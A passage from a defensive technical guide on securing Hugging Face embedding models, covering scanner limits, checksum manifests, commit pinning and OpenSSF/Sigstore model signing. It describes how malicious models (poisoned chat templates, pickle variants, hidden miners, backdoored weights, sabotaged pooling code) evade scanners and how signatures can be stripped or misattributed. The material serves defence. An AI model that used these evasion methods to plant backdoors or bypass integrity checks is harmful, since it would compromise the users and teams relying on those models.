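Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded samples to four hubs. On Hugging Face, four of the five scanners missed all three variants. The fifth, the Hub's import scan, marked two as suspicious but missed the strongest. The other three hubs flagged nothing, but this is little evidence that the attack can evade scanners, because ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models and the one on OpenCSG, a smaller hub, did not scan the uploads.

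### Code that looks ordinary

Several malicious models described in earlier sections got past the Hub's scanners without such advanced methods. ReversingLabs found that the Hub had not marked the two broken pickles as unsafe. Antipov reports that the scanners did not flag the Qwen2 mining campaign, and ThreatRoundup notes that "mistral-7b-utterance", the credential stealer with no weights, drew no warning.

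The Qwen2 miner was in a Python script, which is harder to classify than a list of imports. Legitimate custom code may download extra files, read environment variables to find an access token, or start another program to compile code for a graphics card. A miner's installer does much the same things. A scanner would miss the miner if it ignored all of these actions, but flagging them all would raise false alarms on many good models. Often the difference is in the program that the script downloads, which isn't in the repository and which the attacker can replace after the scan. Checking where the code connects doesn't settle the question either, because legitimate model code and the AI agent's credential stealer both connect to Hugging Face.

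Sabotage of an embedding model could be even harder to recognize, since it needs no network or file access. The example step DecayMeanPooling shrinks the later entries of every vector by design. An attacker could write a step that shrinks certain entries only for texts about one company. Both steps are a few lines of multiplication, and a scanner can't detect the author's intent. A person reading the code might notice the company's name if the attacker left it in readable form.

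### A scan of the whole Hub

The largest recent search for malicious models, a scan Düzgün published on the security site Malspark, found five among the Hub's 3,273,389 public repositories on November 26, 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, and that antivirus programs and pickle scanners had raised no alert on the malicious files.

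The Hub may have had more than five malicious models that day, because Düzgün was looking only for poisoned chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. The count would not have included a repository like qwen2-tiny, with a miner in a Python script and no GGUF file, or a model with altered weights and a clean template. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a suspicious GGUF file without the hidden data, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would remain.

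What a scan could find also depended on its date. The attacker in the main campaign added the malicious template instructions only on the day of the scan, so a search for poisoned templates a day earlier would have found nothing wrong with those templates, even though the trojan was already in the files. The same attacker had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, and a scanner could find nothing in them until someone added files.

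### Why most alarms are false

When malicious models are this rare, even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious repository and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the Hub had exactly the five malicious repositories that Düzgün found, the scanner would raise five true alarms and about 32,734 false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about 3,273 false alarms.

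Five is almost certainly too low. MalHug's 91 in 760,000 would correspond to about 392 malicious repositories in a Hub of this size:

| Malicious repositories | True alarms | False alarms at 1% | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Düzgün's count) | 5 | 32,734 | 1 in 6,548 |
| 392 (MalHug's rate) | 392 | 32,730 | 1 in 84 |

Protect AI's figures from the Hub are similar in magnitude. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the company had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" across 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. The Hub has fewer than four million repositories, so the total probably includes several versions of the same model. At MalHug's rate, four million models would include about 480 malicious ones, so most of the 51,700 probably have risky features but are not attacks.

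A single team has an easier problem than Hugging Face. If it scans 200 models a year with the same 1% false-alarm rate, it can expect about two false alarms and can investigate both. The models it considers also differ from the Hub's average. A new repository from an unknown account deserves more suspicion than one that the developers of a well-known library have maintained for years.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the repositories a team gets from unknown accounts is malicious, which is a deliberately gloomy guess. Out of 10,000 such repositories, 100 are malicious and 9,900 are harmless. The scanner wrongly flags 99 of the harmless ones and passes the other 9,801. What a pass is worth then depends on how many malicious models the scanner catches:

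- If it catches 90 of the 100, then 10 of the 9,811 repositories that pass are malicious, or about 0.1%. A clean result has cut the risk to a tenth.
- If it catches 37, which was the average for the strongest ShadowPickle variant, then 63 of the 9,864 that pass are malicious, or about 0.64%. The risk has barely fallen from the original 1%.

A team can't know beforehand which of these cases it is in, because that depends on the attacker.

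### Scanning as a first filter

The main reason to use open-source scanners is that they are free and easy to run automatically on every download. They would have caught nearly all of the MalHug models. Attackers reuse old methods, and a company infected by a pickle that calls exec would have trouble explaining why it had not checked. A scanner's list of imports is useful even when the scan is inconclusive. The pickle of a plain embedding model should need little beyond PyTorch's own functions and a few basic Python types, so any other import is worth investigating.

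An attacker can download the same free scanners that defenders use and keep changing a model until it passes all of them. A clean result can also do harm if it leads a team to load a stranger's pickle file, allow custom code, or turn off PyTorch's restricted loader when they would otherwise have hesitated.

A scanner is worth running, but only after a team has set stricter rules about which file types it accepts. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 needs neither a pickle nor custom Python code, so a team can refuse both and avoid depending on a scanner's list of dangerous functions. Scanning matters more for an older model that exists only as a pickle, because the team can't use it without accepting some risk.

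Cloudsmith's *securing llm dependencies against serialisation attacks* shows how to run ModelScan on a folder of downloaded models. For a single model, the command would be:

```bash
modelscan -p models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2 --show-skipped
```

The second option lists the files that ModelScan did not examine. Without it, someone could assume that a report of no issues covers the whole folder. An automated check should also treat a scanner error as a failure. If it blocks only models that the scanner flags as malicious, a file that crashes the scanner will reach production.

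## Checksums and pinned versions

A scanner checks whether a file looks dangerous, so it can't detect that two words have been swapped in tokenizer.json. A checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, would reveal the swap if the team had the genuine file's checksum to compare it with. The reliability of this comparison depends largely on where the genuine file's checksum came from.

### SHA-256

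SHA-256 is the usual hash function for this purpose. It takes a file of any practical size and computes a digest of 256 bits, which programs normally print as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes give the same digest on every machine, and a small change gives an unrelated one:

| Text | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

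The digest of model.safetensors, a 90.9-megabyte file, is also 64 characters long. There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest, but nobody is known to have found two that do.

A much simpler checksum, such as the CRC-32 used in ZIP archives, is enough to catch accidental damage. It has 32 bits, so random damage goes undetected about once in 4.3 billion times. But an attacker can edit a file and then adjust four other bytes to restore the original CRC-32 value, so the CRC-32 values inside pytorch_model.bin don't protect against deliberate tampering.

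How hard it is for an attacker to match a file's SHA-256 digest depends on who made the original file. Replacing a genuine model.safetensors with a different file that has the same digest requires a second-preimage attack, which takes about 2^256 attempts by trial and error.

An attacker who makes both files has less work to do. A dishonest publisher could prepare a good model and a bad one with the same digest, offer the good one for review and deliver the bad one later. This is a collision attack, and it can use any two of the attacker's files that share a digest. A set of 2^128 files contains about 2^255 pairs, each with a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is about one half, and the attack takes roughly 2^128 attempts. A machine that computed a billion billion digests a second would need about 11 trillion years.

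These figures assume that nobody has a better method than trial and error. SHA-256 mixes each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers look for better methods by attacking versions with fewer steps. In 2024, *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* set a record for an attack carried out in practice, and described it as "far from threatening" the full function. Progress has been faster since. In *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut the work for 36 steps to 2^58.1, which is within reach of real computers. Attacking 38 steps still takes 2^104.3, which is out of reach, and their method gave no effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256.

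AI might speed up the discovery of weaknesses in hash functions. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, makes signatures out of hash functions, and some versions of it use SHA-256, which is indirect evidence that SHA-256 is unaffected. In July, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) had argued in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that language models would not break the family of methods that includes hash functions. That forecast could be wrong, but a team that keeps a copy of each model it has reviewed can easily compute new digests with a different function at any time.

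### A manifest for the whole folder

The digest of model.safetensors covers nearly all of the model's bytes but not its settings, which are in separate files. To cover the whole folder, a team needs a manifest that lists every file with its digest.

A single digest of all the files joined together can't reliably identify them, because two files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same digest as two containing "a" and "bc". A digest of a ZIP archive identifies that particular archive, but zipping the same files again can give a different digest because the archive also stores dates.

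This function makes a manifest in Python 3.11 or later:

```python
import hashlib
import json
from pathlib import Path

def make_manifest(folder):
    folder = Path(folder)
    digests = {}
    for path in sorted(folder.rglob("*")):
        if path.is_symlink():
            raise SystemExit(f"Link instead of a file: {path}")
        if path.is_file():
            with path.open("rb") as file:
                digest = hashlib.file_digest(file, "sha256").hexdigest()
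            digests[path.relative_to(folder).as_posix()] = digest
    return digests
```

It rejects links because the contents of a linked folder would otherwise stay off the list. It also leaves out empty folders such as 2_Normalize, as Git does. After reviewing the model, the team saves the result outside the model's folder:

```python
record = Path("minilm-manifest.json")
record.write_text(json.dumps(make_manifest("models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2"), indent=2))
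```

Before each deployment, a program makes a new manifest and compares it with the saved one:

```python
expected = json.loads(Path("minilm-manifest.json").read_text())
found = make_manifest("models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2")

for name in sorted(expected.keys() | found.keys()):
    if expected.get(name) != found.get(name):
        print("Does not match:", name)
if found != expected:
    raise SystemExit("Model rejected")
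```

Now suppose someone edits 1_Pooling/config.json so that the model uses CLS pooling instead of mean pooling, and also adds a file called adapter_config.json. The comparison might look like this, with invented digests cut to eight characters:

| File | Saved manifest | New manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7be2c914 | 7be2c914 | Match |
| tokenizer.json | 03d8f56a | 03d8f56a | Match |
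| modules.json | e96b1027 | e96b1027 | Match |
| 1_Pooling/config.json | c05a73e1 | 19f4b88d | Changed |
| adapter_config.json | not listed | 8d3160fc | Added |

A team that checked only the weights would have approved this model, although nearly every vector it produces would be wrong.

An attacker could change the model's output by adding a file, even if every file on the list is intact. When the optional PEFT library is installed, Transformers checks for adapter_config.json and, if the file is present, combines the network with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The common command sha256sum --check would not detect the added file because it reads only the files on its list. The Python comparison rejects the folder because it compares the file names in the folder with those on the list.

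The manifest needs better protection than the model. If the same people can write to both, an attacker with their access can alter the model and then save a matching manifest. A team can also compute the SHA-256 digest of the manifest itself. This 64-character string covers the whole folder and is short enough to keep in a deployment script or a review ticket.

### How the Hub identifies a model's contents

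Each repository on the Hub is a Git repository, and Git, much like a manifest, records a hash for each file. For each folder, it makes a list, called a tree, of the names and hashes of the folder's contents, and hashes that list. A commit contains the hash of the top folder's tree, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. Git hashes all of this to produce the commit hash, which is 40 hexadecimal characters long. If someone edits 1_Pooling/config.json, the file's hash changes, which changes the tree for 1_Pooling, the tree for the top folder and finally the commit hash.

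Weights are too big to keep in Git, so Git stores a small text file, called a pointer, in their place. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer includes the SHA-256 digest of the large file's contents. Pointers came from Git LFS, an older system for large files, which Hugging Face set out to replace when it bought XetHub in August 2024. The new system, Xet, splits files into chunks and stores repeated chunks only once. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains that the Hub still tracks large files with LFS pointers. Checking weights against a SHA-256 digest therefore works as before.

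Xet also gives each file its own identifier. According to Hugging Face's description of the protocol, the Hub returns this identifier in the X-Xet-Hash header. It has 64 hexadecimal characters, like a SHA-256 digest, but is calculated differently, so the two won't match even when the file is intact.

Small files, such as the settings files in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, have weaker protection because Git identifies them with SHA-1, an older hash function with a 160-bit output. The third-party tool hfutils must therefore use SHA-256 for large files and SHA-1 for the rest when it compares local files with the Hub's record.

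Cimpanu recounts in *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* how researchers broke SHA-1 in theory in 2005 and produced the first real collision in 2017. A later method lets attackers choose how each of the two colliding files begins, which makes it easier to forge a useful file.

The danger of relying on SHA-1 is still small for a settings file. Nobody has a practical way to match the SHA-1 hash of a file that someone else wrote, so an outsider can't forge a replacement for the existing config.json. Only someone who wrote both versions could create a collision, such as the publisher or someone whose edit the publisher accepted. The known methods also fill part of each file with random-looking bytes, and a JSON parser would reject most of those. A small binary file would hide them more easily.

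Git stores the pointers to the weights as small files, so a commit hash depends on SHA-1 even for the weights. A team that makes its own SHA-256 manifest can check the weights without relying on SHA-1.

### Branch names and commit hashes

The revision argument, which selects the version to download, accepts a branch name:

```python
model = SentenceTransformer(
    "sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2",
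    revision="main",
)
```

It also accepts a full commit hash (this one is invented):

```python
model = SentenceTransformer(
    "sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2",
    revision="4f1c0e9ab27d53866e0b9d1f7a3c528e64d0b7f1",
)
```

| Revision | What the user gets | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| None, or "main" | The newest commit on the main branch | Anyone who can write to the repository |
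| A tag, such as "v1.0" | The commit that the tag currently points to | Anyone who can move the tag |
| A full commit hash | The files in that commit | Nobody, as long as the Hub sends the right files |

Even well-run repositories keep changing. For example, Aarsen changed a tokenizer setting in an established Sentence Transformers model on January 28, 2026, to keep it compatible with version 5 of Transformers, according to a commit history that Palo Alto Networks lists for the model.

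A pinned commit hash has to be complete. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* treats a revision as a commit hash only if it is exactly 40 hexadecimal characters, so the seven-character short form that websites often display doesn't qualify. If the revision is a full hash and the file is already in the cache, the library uses the cached file without contacting the Hub.

A commit hash also ties a review to particular files. In the Stella discussion that MeanBean-05 started, Aarsen gave the full hash of what was then the latest commit, so readers can still fetch that version.

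Pinning a model to a commit hash protects users if someone takes over an abandoned account name, because the new owner can't give altered files the old hash. A program that pins the commit will probably stop with an error instead of loading the altered files.

The guarantee depends on the Hub because the usual download library requests the files in a commit but never recalculates the commit hash. An intruder with control of the Hub's servers could therefore send different files. Downloading with git clone is safer in this respect, since Git recalculates the hashes of the files it receives and Git LFS checks the SHA-256 digests of the large ones. Comparing the download with a saved manifest also works, whichever program fetched it.

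### Code in a second repository

Pinning a model's commit doesn't pin any code it takes from a second repository, where the library normally uses the newest version.

Transformers has a separate argument for this, code_revision. According to Sentence Transformers, options in model_kwargs go to the function that loads the network and those in config_kwargs go to the one that loads its settings. Either can involve custom code, so both need the argument:

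```python
code = "b83e51d09c7f2a4468ebd3105f97c62a0e1d4b75"   # invented

model = SentenceTransformer(
    "my-user/my-model",
    revision="4f1c0e9ab27d53866e0b9d1f7a3c528e64d0b7f1",
    trust_remote_code=True,
    model_kwargs={"code_revision": code},
    config_kwargs={"code_revision": code},
)
```

Relying on a single version value alone would be unwise because it can't pin code from two repositories, and whether it applies to every custom step may depend on the library version.

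Copying the code is more dependable. The team downloads both repositories at fixed commits, reads the Python files and puts them in the model's folder. It then shortens the entry "my-user/my-model-implementation--decay_pooling.DecayMeanPooling" to "decay_pooling.DecayMeanPooling", so the library looks for the code in that folder. A manifest made after this edit covers both the model and its code. If the team overlooked a reference to remote files, loading the folder with local_files_only=True raises an error instead of downloading them. The code could still fetch something while it runs, and the only way to prevent this is to run it on a machine without network access.

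### Verifying files with Hugging Face's tools

Hugging Face's command-line program, hf, can download a fixed version and then check it. The first command below leaves out every .bin file, which excludes the pickle:

```bash
hf download sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2 \
  --revision 4f1c0e9ab27d53866e0b9d1f7a3c528e64d0b7f1 \
  --exclude "*.bin" \
  --local-dir models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2

rm -r models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2/.cache

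hf cache verify sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2 \
  --revision 4f1c0e9ab27d53866e0b9d1f7a3c528e64d0b7f1 \
  --local-dir models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2 \
  --fail-on-extra-files
```

The second command removes a hidden folder where hf download keeps notes about the transfer. Those notes aren't part of the model and could count as extra files.

The third command computes the hash of each file and compares it with the Hub's record for that commit. If all the files match, it prints the number of files it verified and the words "no checksum mismatches". If a file differs, the command lists the problem and exits with a non-zero status, according to Hugging Face's guide. An automated deployment can treat that status as a failure.

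By default, the command doesn't fail when files are missing or extra. The options `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files` change that. The example leaves out `--fail-on-missing-files` because the `.bin` files are missing on purpose. The team can check for other missing files with its own manifest, which lists exactly the files it decided to keep.

The command `hf cache verify` checks the cache by default, but it can also check an ordinary folder if given `--local-dir`. Wauplin, a maintainer, asked for folder support in a Hugging Face (2025) code discussion, while admitting that the command's name was "a bit counter-intuitive".

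The cache needs checking too. It names each file after the file's hash, and a folder for each commit links to the files that belong to it. Editing a file doesn't change its name, so an altered model.safetensors still has the original's hash as its name, and the change can go unnoticed until someone recalculates the hash.

### Where the reference comes from

Someone who can replace a file can often replace the digest beside it. If an attacker uploads new weights to the real all-MiniLM-L6-v2 repository, the Hub will compute and display their digest. A user who downloads the main branch and runs `hf cache verify` will see no mismatches, because the command compares the attacker's file with a digest computed from that same file.

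This objection is sound for any digest that comes from the same place as the file, but it depends on which place the attacker controls. The Hub's record is independent of a company's mirror and a server's cache, so it can expose tampering in either of them, but not at the Hub itself.

| Source of the reference | Mirror or cache altered | Publisher's account stolen | Hub's servers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
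| The Hub's current record | Detects it | Misses it, unless the user pinned an earlier commit | Misses it |
| A digest the team recorded at its first review | Detects it | Detects it if the change came after the review | Detects it if the change came after the review |
| A digest from an independent channel | Detects it | Detects it, unless the attacker controls that channel too | Detects it |
| The publisher's signature | Detects it | Detects it, unless the attacker also has the signing key | Detects it |

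An independent channel could be the publisher's own website, a printed paper or another company that downloaded the model last year. It has to be independent in practice. If one employee's laptop holds the passwords for both the Hub account and the website, an attacker who takes over the laptop can change both. Many embedding models may have no independent channel.

Any team can record its own digest when it first reviews a model, but if the files had already been tampered with, the digest will match the tampered files. SSH, a tool for logging in to other machines, has the same weakness. It usually stores a server's key on the first connection and warns the user if the key changes, so if the first connection went to an impostor, it stores the impostor's key. A team can reduce this risk by choosing an older commit, because other people have had more time to notice a problem in a commit that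 has been public for two years than in one from last night. It can also compare its digest with that of another team that downloaded the same commit at a different time.

A publisher's signature on the manifest can protect against a stolen access token, but many signatures use 256-bit elliptic curves, which may no longer be secure. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes from a US government warning in December that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. A digest that a team recorded itself doesn't depend on these curves.

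For most teams, recording a manifest at first review is the best place to start. It needs no cooperation from the publisher, and it detects later changes wherever they happen.

### Malicious models and updates

If a model was malicious when the team first downloaded it, the manifest will pin the malicious version, and later checksum comparisons will pass. The team has to find the problem during review, before recording the digest.

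Pinning can prolong the harm from a bad commit, because a team that pinned it will keep using it after the publisher uploads a clean version, while users of `main` will get the clean version the next time they download. Someone therefore has to watch for warnings about each pinned model and decide when to move to a newer commit.

Manifests make that decision easier, because comparing the old and new ones shows which files changed. In the history Palo Alto Networks lists, 12 of the 20 commits add ONNX or OpenVINO files, and several others only edit documentation. A team that runs the PyTorch version from model.safetensors could accept most of those updates after a brief look. A change to tokenizer.json deserves a line-by-line comparison, followed by a test that embeds the same sentences with both versions, including some that use the words whose entries changed.

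## Signed models

A team's own manifest can reveal later changes, but as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, a saved hash can't show that the bytes were ever the right ones. A publisher's signature can fill this gap if the user knows whose signature to expect.

### How a digital signature works

A signer generates a key pair, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key. Only someone with the private key can make a signature, which anyone can then check using the public key.

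RSA, an older signature method, shows the idea with small numbers. Suppose the public key is (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the file's digest is 4.

- To sign, the publisher computes 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
- To verify, the user computes 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the digest.
- If someone alters the file and its digest becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so verification fails. The attacker would need the signature 14, which the private key produces easily.

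With numbers this small, an attacker could find 14 by trying every possibility. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Model signatures mostly use elliptic curves, where the private key is a number d and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself d times. The method is secure only if nobody can work out d from the public key. The US government's December warning casts doubt on this for 256-bit curves.

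A valid signature doesn't reveal who holds the private key, so users need some other way to find that out.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for signing a whole model folder, OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced it in June 2025. Signing all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in this format takes four steps:

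1. The tool hashes every file in the folder, normally with SHA-256. It can split very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel, but this model is too small to need that.
2. It builds a manifest of the file names and digests, and puts it in a standard wrapper called an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the statement with the private key. One signature therefore covers the weights, the tokenizer and all the settings.
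4. It stores the statement, the signature and the information needed to check them in one file, called a Sigstore bundle. This file is separate from the model, so the model's own files stay exactly as they were.

Signing each file separately would be weaker. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could replace the pooling file in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with one that the same publisher had signed for a CLS-pooling model. Every file would still have a valid signature, but the model would produce the wrong vectors.

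To verify the model, the tool checks that the signature matches the statement and comes from the signer the user named. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the digests with the signed list. In Red Hat's example, verification succeeded on an intact language model. After someone deleted config.json, it failed because the folder no longer matched the signed list, although the signature was still valid.

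### Three ways to identify the signer

OMS lets the publisher sign with a bare key, a certificate or Sigstore, an open-source signing service that works with ordinary logins.

| Method | What the user must know beforehand | What a thief can do | How a user might accept the wrong signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare public key | The publisher's exact public key | Sign with a stolen key until every user stops trusting it | By taking the key from a counterfeit repository |
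| Certificate | Which authority to trust, and which name to expect | Sign with a stolen key until the certificate expires or the authority cancels it | By accepting any name that the authority has certified |
| Sigstore | The signer's exact identity and login provider | Get new certificates with a stolen login until the owner regains control | By copying the identity from a counterfeit model card |

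Signing with a bare key is the simplest method and needs no outside service. It suits a company that signs models for its own servers, because the same administrators can install the public key on each one. It works less well between strangers, because a publisher that loses control of the key has to reach every user and persuade them to replace it.

A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular name. Users can then trust one authority instead of collecting a key from each publisher, but they also depend on that authority's competence. Larson's *Information for Python users regarding eMudhra / emSign CA certificate security incident* (October 2026) told Python users to update several packages at once because of a failure at the certificate company eMudhra. In the same discussion, Christian Heimes explained that eight of its certificate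 authorities had private keys below 256, so anyone could find each key by trying at most 255 numbers. These authorities issued certificates for websites, but the same mistake at a model-signing authority would let anyone sign models as any publisher it had certified.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. When a publisher signs a model with it, the following happens:

1. The tool creates a new key pair for this signature only.
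2. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which gives the tool a token proving the login.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the publisher's identity, such as an email address. It lasts about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the model, and Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the event.
5. The tool discards the private key.

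A user can verify the model years after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Automated systems can also sign, in which case the identity is the address of a particular workflow, such as a release script on GitHub.

PyPI (2024), the main site for Python packages, adopted identity-based signing partly because lost and stolen keys were among the most common failures of its older method. An attacker who steals a login can still sign, but Sigstore records the signature in a log and never removes entries, so the misuse stays visible. A rogue insider can also sign models as the company, and the company will find out only if someone watches the log for its name, which Sigstore provides a tool to do. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it claims that the log keeps a rogue insider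 from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

Until recently, a flaw in Sigstore made stolen logins much more dangerous. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, 2026, explains that Sigstore accepted a faulty public key for which one 64-byte signature was valid for every message. An attacker with a single stolen login token could get a certificate for this key and a timestamp for the signature. Because the signature never changed, the old timestamp would also fit any file the attacker signed later, so the ten-minute limit gave no protection. Sigstore's maintainers fixed their Go, Rust and Python libraries on November 22, the day Chainguard reported the flaw.

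### Signing and verifying all-MiniLM-L6-v2

The reference tool for OMS is a Python package, model-signing. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the October 2025 release that these commands use:

```bash
pip install --upgrade "model-signing==1.1.1" sigstore

model_signing sign models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2 --signature minilm.sig
```

The first command lists sigstore separately because model-signing accepts any sigstore version from 4.0 onward, so pip might otherwise keep a version with the November flaw. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the model-signing package, since a counterfeit verifier could accept any model.

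The second command asks the signer to log in, then writes the signature to minilm.sig. A team that has reviewed another publisher's model can sign its own copy, and its servers can refuse any model without the team's signature. Signing with a login records the signer's identity in a public log, so a team that wants privacy can use a bare key or run its own Sigstore service.

To verify the folder, a server runs:

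```bash
model_signing verify models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2 \
  --signature minilm.sig \
  --identity "reviewer@example.com" \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

PROVIDER is the address of the service the signer logged in with, such as https://github.com/login/oauth for GitHub. If the signature, the identity and all the digests are correct, the tool prints "Verification succeeded".

Option names may differ in other versions. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for Red Hat's copy of the project, uses `--identity-provider` instead of `--identity_provider`. Running `model_signing verify --help` shows which form the installed version expects.

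Anyone who sets up this check should also test it on a model that ought to fail. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the command-line tool in version 1.0 could report that verification had passed and exit with a success code even when verification had failed. Changing one character in a copy of config.json and running the command again would have revealed the bug in a minute. Version 1.0.1 fixed it.

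### Missing signatures

An attacker who can't forge a model's signature may be able to delete it. This works if the deployment script verifies signed models but also accepts unsigned ones, which is a tempting design while most publishers don't sign.

Sentence Transformers loads models without checking for a signature, so a team has to add the check itself. Software packages have the same problem. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested 25 programs that download packages, using a simulated repository that inserted malicious code. Only the Go program verified signatures by default, and six others could if the user configured them to.

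In December 2024, attackers published two batches of malicious releases of software from Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that the first batch came out of the project's own release workflow and carried valid signed records. The attackers uploaded the second batch with a leaked token, and it had no signed records. A user who required a signed record would have rejected the second batch but installed the first.

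The rule should name the required signer for each model. For example, the server should load all-MiniLM-L6-v2 only if it has a valid signature from that signer. If the publisher doesn't sign the model, the rule can name the team's own reviewer instead.

### Files outside the manifest

A signature protects only the files it lists. The signing tool leaves out Git's own files by default, and a signer can exclude others. Since version 1.1.0, the tool has recorded the signer's exclusions in the signature and automatically ignored those files during verification. If a publisher excluded config_sentence_transformers.json, for example, an attacker could add a default prompt to it and the model would still pass verification.

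Verification can also miss added files. By default, the tool rejects a folder that contains unsigned files, but the option `--ignore_unsigned_files` turns this check off. A user might set it to silence an error about a stray text file. An attacker could then add `adapter_config.json` and extra weights, and verification would still succeed.

A user can read the signed list, including any exclusions, with a command adapted from Red Hat's example:

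```bash
jq -r .dsseEnvelope.payload minilm.sig | base64 -d | jq .
```

Some exclusions are reasonable, because other people may later want to add signed records, such as test results, to a model's folder, and each new file would break the original signature. *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (ralphbean, December 2025) proposed that the tool skip such files by default. The developers put the proposal on hold in April 2026 until they had a general approach to exclusions.

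If a publisher signs a folder that includes pytorch_model.bin and the user downloads everything except that pickle, the folder won't match the signed list. The safest solution is to download the whole folder, verify it, delete the pickle and record a new manifest. Verification only hashes the pickle, so it doesn't run any code inside it.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose a publisher discovers that one version of a model has a damaged tokenizer, fixes it and signs the new version. The signature on the old version remains valid. An attacker who controls a company's mirror could keep serving the old files with the old signature, and the signature check would pass on every server. Sigstore's log wouldn't help, because the publisher did sign that version.

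This poses little risk to a team that pins its models, since the team compares each download with the manifest of the version it chose. The risk is greater for a program that automatically accepts the newest model with a valid signature. Such a program needs a trustworthy statement of which version is newest. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, provides this through signed lists with version numbers and expiry dates. A program that has seen list 12 refuses list 11, and an attacker can't serve list 12 forever because it expires. The model-signing tool can use this framework to update its information about Sigstore, but an OMS signature on a model has no expiry date.

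### Valid signatures from the wrong person

The owner of a look-alike account such as sentence-transformer can log in to Sigstore and give a counterfeit model a valid signature. The verify command requires the signer's expected identity, which helps only if the user gets it from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the counterfeit model card includes a verification command with the attacker's email address, a careful user could copy it, see "Verification succeeded" and trust the model more than before.

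The certificate method has a similar weakness. NVIDIA's verify command specifies which certificate to trust but not which signer. This is fine if NVIDIA uses the certificate only to sign models. But if a company supplied the root certificate it uses for all its staff, a signature from any employee with a suitable certificate might pass.

Someone who registers an abandoned GitHub account's name might also be able to sign with the former owner's workflow identity, because that identity contains the account's name. The package site npm had a related problem in 2026 because it had tied publishing rights to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. It now cancels configurations that nobody validates within 48 hours.

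### Who signs models

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company adopting model signing. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signed models have a badge on the website, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to check a model's signature independently with NVIDIA's certificate.

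Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the models, so an intruder there could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A team can avoid this by saving the certificate once and reusing that copy. The badge also doesn't prove that a model's maker published the files. NVIDIA's example is Llama 3.1, a language model made by Meta, but the signature shows only that NVIDIA published these files.

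OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states that Google built OMS into Kaggle, its data-science site, but describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. Authors uploaded models as usual, and the site automatically signed them with the uploader's Kaggle identity. This takes authors no effort, so many more would probably sign. But if an attacker uploaded a model from a stolen account, the site would sign it under the real owner's name.

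The Hub, which matters most for embedding models, did not sign models in late 2025 and probably still doesn't. ralphbean notes in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that the OMS project planned to work with Hugging Face on a signing feature. Publishers can sign a folder and upload the signature by hand, but there is no evidence that the sentence-transformers account does this. Users can check the repository for a signature file such as model.sig, although publishers don't yet agree on the name.

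Software for checking signatures on company servers is also at an early stage. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of its signing product list AI model signing as a "Technology Preview". Sigstore has announced a tool that validates models on Kubernetes. The model-signing package is still labeled "Alpha" on its download page, despite its stable 1.0 release in April 2025.

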